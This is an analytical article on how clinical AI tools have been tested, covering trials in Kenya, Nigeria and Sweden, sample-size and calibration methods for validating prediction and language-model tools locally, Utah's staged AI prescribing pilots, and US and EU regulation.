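A randomised trial of version 2, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included missed diagnoses, unplanned emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms.

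Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were not spread evenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the tool group and 9% of the other group. If failures were more common at such clinics regardless of who treated the patient, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

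The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It could also have missed benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear. A clinical officer told WNYC, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A baby sent home with an undetected defect might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days.

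The notes improved again, with the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan each about 1.7 times as high. But antibiotic prescribing for the tracked conditions did not clearly change. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and mostly or fully appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% completely and 57% partly, and ignored the rest. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

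### Testing decisions in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better notes meant better decisions at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patient visits, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated each patient separately, then compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

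The health workers said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The laboratory results don't support them.

| Condition | Workers' plans with a test, before feedback | After feedback | Physicians' plans with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The drop in malaria testing was an improvement, because the study took place in the dry season and few patients had malaria. But almost all the extra tests for the other two conditions were for patients who didn't have them. Missed cases of anaemia hardly changed, at about 10% of the patients assessed for it. In one visit, the model advised a health worker to confirm that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria.

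The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. GPT-5 classified 53% of them as bringing the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they barely distinguished between the two. Agreement with the physician is an imperfect standard, though, because the physicians missed about as many cases of anaemia as the health workers did.

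The most important result for interpreting other studies is that the model's measured benefit depended on who judged the plans. Academic physicians reviewed the notes of 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected mainly because the clinic physicians' ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was 16 percentage points lower after the model's feedback. The clinic physicians, who had examined the same patients, found a difference of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have been right about the long-term value of treating it, or the clinic physicians may have known that more treatment would not work for those patients. The error rates in Korom and colleagues' study also come from reviewers who never saw the patients.

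### Why did AI-supported mammography work?

In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, with no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the cancer news service ecancer (January 2026).

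The percentages are cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. That drop alone would have raised the share only from 73.8% to about 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, roughly 30% more by these figures. Some of these extra cancers may be slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed the woman, so the trial gives stronger evidence that AI improves detection than that it improves health.

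Reading mammograms was a much narrower task than handling a primary care visit. The software needs only the mammogram, so it doesn't depend on a patient to mention the right symptom. It gives a risk score and marks suspicious areas in a fixed format that radiologists can learn to interpret. They can also check a marked area against the image, whereas a health worker in Kano could do little to check a paragraph of advice.

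AI tools do not always help, even when the task is narrow and the users are trained. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone did better than the radiologists in both cases. The Swedish programme also used the risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, and this worked without anyone having to be persuaded by the AI.

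The Swedish trial was also more than ten times the size of the Kenyan one. Simulations run after the Kenyan trial suggested that it would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. There could therefore be a similar benefit in primary care that no trial so far has been large enough to detect.

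## How should a tool be tested before a hospital relies on it?

Few hospitals could run a trial as large as the Swedish one, but most can check a tool on their own patients. A sound check tests the exact version the hospital will use, covers several hundred to a few thousand cases, and continues after launch. It can measure accuracy and calibration well, but it can't rule out rare serious errors.

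### Testing a prediction model

Riley and colleagues divide the testing of a prediction model into five steps: finding suitable data, applying the model, measuring its performance, assessing its clinical usefulness and reporting the results.

The test data should match the hospital's patients and the decision the tool will inform. Suppose a hospital wants to use a pneumonia score at admission to decide who needs closer monitoring. The test should include every adult admitted with pneumonia and use the breathing rate that nurses recorded at admission. Using the highest rate of the day would give the score information that doctors don't have when they decide. Research databases can also be too narrow. UK Biobank, for example, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data leaves doubt about how well a tool works for younger and older patients.

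The analyst then applies the model unchanged, using code instead of calculating each risk by hand. Some patients will be missing the value of a predictor, perhaps because nobody recorded whether they were confused. Developers occasionally specify how to handle missing values, and if they do, the test should follow their rule. Otherwise, Riley and colleagues suggest trying several plausible methods, such as filling in a typical value or estimating it from the other predictors. Leaving these patients out would make the test unlike the ward, where staff need scores for them too.

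The results should include the c-statistic, a calibration curve and net benefit. The curve should be smooth, because a plot of a few grouped points can hide errors. Riley and colleagues sorted the patients in their heart-attack example into ten equal groups. Nine groups had predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so plotting only ten points would have hidden most of the overestimation among the sickest patients.

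Clinicians and patients should agree on the decision threshold before anyone calculates net benefit. At thresholds below 38%, the breast cancer model in the same paper was no better than treating everybody. A clinic that would offer treatment at a 20% risk of recurrence would gain nothing from using the model.

### How many patients does a test need?

The answer depends on how precise the hospital wants each result to be. For the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), the usual formula is

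standard error of log(O/E) = √((1 − p) / (np))

where n is the number of patients and p is the share who have the event. If 7% of patients die and the hospital wants a standard error of 0.1, it needs 0.93 / (0.07 × 0.1²), or about 1,330 patients, 93 of whom will have died. If the observed ratio is 1, its 95% confidence interval will run from about 0.82 to 1.22. This is precise enough to expose a score that predicts twice as many deaths as occur, but not one that is off by 10%.

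For uncommon events, the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) gave a similar, older rule of thumb in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommending at least 100 events and ideally 200.

Estimating other measures can require many more patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) worked through the example of a model that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. In that example, 43% of patients did.

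| What the test should estimate | Target width of 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit at a 30% threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

The test should use the largest of these sample sizes. With 949 patients, simulated calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated model differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With only 100 events, they differed by 20 to 25 points, so a well-calibrated model could easily look poorly calibrated. Increasing the sample to 2,137 patients made the curves only slightly more consistent. If 5% of patients will have missing data, the hospital should collect 999 records to end up with 949 complete ones.

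A hospital that admits 600 pneumonia patients a year would need more than two years of records to reach 1,330 patients. Old records are available immediately, but the older they are, the less the patients and their treatment resemble today's. Small hospitals may do better to pool recent records with neighbouring hospitals.

### What should the next hospital expect?

Developers who have data from several hospitals can estimate how much a model's performance varies between them by leaving out each hospital in turn, building the model on the others and testing it on the one left out. Statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. With ten hospitals, it gives ten results, and the developers then build the final model on data from all ten.

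Analysts can summarise such results with a prediction interval, the range in which a new hospital's result will probably fall. An approximate version is

pooled value ± t × √(variance between hospitals + squared standard error of the pooled value)

where t is a little over 2 if there are 20 or so hospitals. A confidence interval for the average leaves out the variance between hospitals, so it can become very narrow as more hospitals join, even if their results differ widely.

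For the covid-19 mortality model tested in 24 cohorts, the prediction interval for the c-statistic was 0.63 to 0.87. The interval is symmetrical on the log-odds scale, and if results are normally distributed on that scale, the model would have a c-statistic below 0.70 at about one in seven new hospitals.

The intervals for calibration are more useful to a hospital planning to adopt the model. Van Calster and colleagues give a pooled calibration slope of 0.50, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.66, so the predictions will very probably be too extreme at the next hospital as well. The pooled O/E ratio was 0.65, but its interval extends well above 1, so the next hospital needs its own data to find out whether the model will predict too many deaths or too few.

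### Silent running

After testing the tool on old records, a hospital can run it on current patients without showing staff the results. This reveals practical problems that the first test may miss, such as data that arrive too late. With version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, for example, the hospital could measure how often sepsis begins before the blood count is ready. It can also count the alerts per shift and check how many come before the doctor's first order for antibiotics.

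During a silent run, the tool's predictions are hidden from clinicians and nobody acts on them, so the predictions can't change the outcomes. This may be the last chance to measure calibration before care based on the predictions starts to affect those outcomes. The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if a hidden prediction points to an emergency that nobody is treating.

A silent run can't show whether staff will follow the tool's advice. At Penda Health in Kenya, for example, red alerts made little difference at first. The next step is therefore a limited launch with close supervision, or a randomised trial if the hospital is large enough.

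### Recalibration and monitoring

If a model ranks patients well but gets their risks wrong, the hospital can usually correct it with two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The analyst estimates a and b by fitting a regression to data from the hospital's own patients. If a is −0.9 and b is 0.7 for the pneumonia score, the predicted risk for the confused 80-year-old who is breathing fast falls from 25% to 16%, and the risk for the healthier 60-year-old rises from 1.8% to 2.4%. The c-statistic stays the same. This correction removed much of the harm in the Tufts group's tests on trial data. The hospital should check the corrected model on later patients, because it will look too good on the patients used to estimate a and b.

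Calibration can drift again after that. Van Calster and colleagues describe kidney injury models that researchers built on American veterans' hospital records from 2003 and followed until 2012. The c-statistic stayed near 0.75, but every type of model, from regression to neural networks, increasingly overestimated risk.

A single hospital may take a long time to notice such drift. With 600 pneumonia patients and 42 deaths a year, an O/E ratio of 1 has a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.34 after a year, and 0.56 to 1.79 after three months. So the hospital should also monitor figures that change sooner, such as the average predicted risk, the share of missing values and the number of alerts. It should record which patients received extra care because of the score, or it may mistake prevented deaths for poor calibration.

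### Adapting the test to language-model tools

The same steps apply to a language-model tool, though each needs adapting. The test cases should be a random sample of questions that the hospital's own doctors have recently asked, including incomplete and badly worded ones. They should contain only what the doctor knew at the time. Unpublished questions are also unlikely to be in the model's training data. If the tool is an agent that interviews patients, the sample should consist of whole consultations and include people with nothing seriously wrong.

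Applying the model unchanged means keeping the same version, prompt, settings and any sources the tool searches throughout the test. The hospital should record all of these with the date, and finish adjusting the prompt before anyone sees the test cases. If the supplier can't guarantee a fixed version, the test result may no longer apply after the next unannounced update.

At least two specialists should grade each answer without knowing whether it came from the tool, a rival product or one of the hospital's doctors. Including the doctors' answers is worth the extra work because the hospital can't judge whether 90% accuracy is good without knowing how often its doctors are right. The graders should record dangerous errors separately from minor omissions. An LLM judge could take over some of the grading once the hospital has checked that it agrees with the specialists on local answers.

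To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, the hospital needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385 cases

The margin of error is much wider for any one group of patients. If 40 of the 385 cases involve children, the accuracy for children is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

Answers can change from one run to the next, so the hospital should put at least some questions to the tool several times. A tool that is right 90% of the time on every question needs different safeguards from one that is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest. But repeated runs are a poor substitute for more cases. If 200 cases are run five times each, and answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 238 separate cases (1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.8)).

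After an update, the hospital can run the same cases again and count the answers that changed. Suppose the new version corrects 12 of the 385 answers but gets 10 wrong that were previously right. Accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, but doctors can no longer rely on those 10 answers, and somebody should read them. The hospital should withhold the test cases from the supplier and replace some regularly, or the tool may gradually become fitted to those cases.

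### Utah's acne pilot

A prescribing pilot in Utah shows how much a staged launch can establish. Nolla Health's app asks adults about their skin, scans their face from five angles and picks a treatment from a pre-approved list of creams and other topical products. The app doesn't cover severe acne. The one-year pilot began in October 2026. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's three stages.

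| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs on some details. It mentions one physician in stage 1 and reports daily reviews in stage 2, while ABC News reports reviews at least weekly.

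A pilot with no serious errors in its first 100 patients can't confidently exclude a true error rate of 3%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is still about 5% for a 3% rate and 100 patients. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit on the rate falls to about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives a quick estimate of these limits. The 385-case test above has a limit of 0.8%, and excluding a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

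Serious harm from an acne cream should be rare anyway, so even a mediocre tool would probably pass that part of the test. The agreement target is harder to meet. A tool with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach the target of 95 out of 100 only about 6% of the time. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, and a tool with a true rate of exactly 96% would miss the target by chance about one time in five. But physicians reviewing a proposed prescription may accept one they would not have written themselves.

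Stage 3 is the weakest at detecting errors that patients don't notice. If the app issued 200 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, the monthly sample of 20 would include a wrong one only about 18% of the time. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), could help because it lets the company give approved outside auditors de-identified patient data for external validation. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

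Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews prescriptions, has a larger first stage. According to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random. If they found no serious errors in those 250, the true rate of serious errors for that class could still be up to 1.2%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a system that renews blood-pressure drugs safely may not renew antidepressants as safely. The state medical board nevertheless called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

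### What must developers prove by law?

In the United States, some decision-support software can reach hospitals without federal review of its accuracy. A 2016 law excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation.

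The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software is more permissive than the previous version. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the agency intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". The guidance doesn't define that phrase. Software that supports time-critical decisions is also no longer automatically a device, according to the National Law Review. The day after releasing the guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports.

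The FDA still regulates some prediction models. The law firm AGG, in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, says that software predicting future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can be exempt, but not if it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts imminent events. A sepsis model that gives a few hours' warning would presumably need FDA review. Nolla's app doesn't seem to fit the exemption either, because it analyses face scans and, after stage 1, prescribes without a doctor's prior approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app needs FDA review, because a state can waive only its own laws.

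Letting doctors review the basis for a recommendation is a weak substitute for evidence that the recommendation is right, because the false-reliance study found that a citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

The rules for generative AI medical devices may change. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It is considering whether some should have to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's discussion paper imposes no duties yet.

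The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more demanding. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their data and testing, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and monitor it after sale. The test data must also take account of the setting where people will use the system, but the Act does not require an independent test at each hospital. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Meanwhile, software that counts as a medical device still needs a clinical evaluation under the EU's medical device rules.

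### Is local testing worth the delay?

Provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Making developers pay for testing is reasonable, since many hospitals lack the staff to do it. But developers don't have each hospital's patients and questions, and they have an interest in the result. Instead of running the test themselves, they could fund it and supply a fixed version of the tool, while someone else chooses the cases and grades the answers.

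A modest test takes fairly little specialist time. If two specialists each spend five minutes on each of 385 answers, the grading takes about 64 hours. Grading colleagues' answers as well would double that. Trials take much longer. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) considers a certified model that recommends treatments for multiple sclerosis. A trial would need 1,380 patients per group and could take four years to show that the model raised treatment success from 65% to 70%. By then, a language-model tool would have gone through many versions, so requiring a new trial for each one is unrealistic.

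Delaying a useful tool can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could keep such tools from patients (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The Chamber represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is legitimate.

A hospital can roughly estimate whether testing a tool before using it is worth the delay. Suppose the tool prevents one serious error per 1,000 visits if it works and causes one per 1,000 if it doesn't. At a hospital with 20,000 visits a year, delaying a good tool for a three-month test allows five errors that the tool would have prevented. If the tool is harmful and the hospital would otherwise take a year to notice, the test avoids 20 errors. The three-month test is worth the delay if the tool has more than a 20% chance of being harmful, and a one-month test is worth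 it if the chance is more than about 8%. Both figures assume that the test always detects a harmful tool, so the real thresholds would be somewhat higher.

The case for waiting is weaker where the alternative is no care at all, or where mistakes are mild and easy to reverse, as with most acne creams. It is stronger for a tool that acts before a doctor has checked its advice. Tests on old records add little delay if the hospital runs them while it negotiates the contract, and hospitals with similar patients can share the results.
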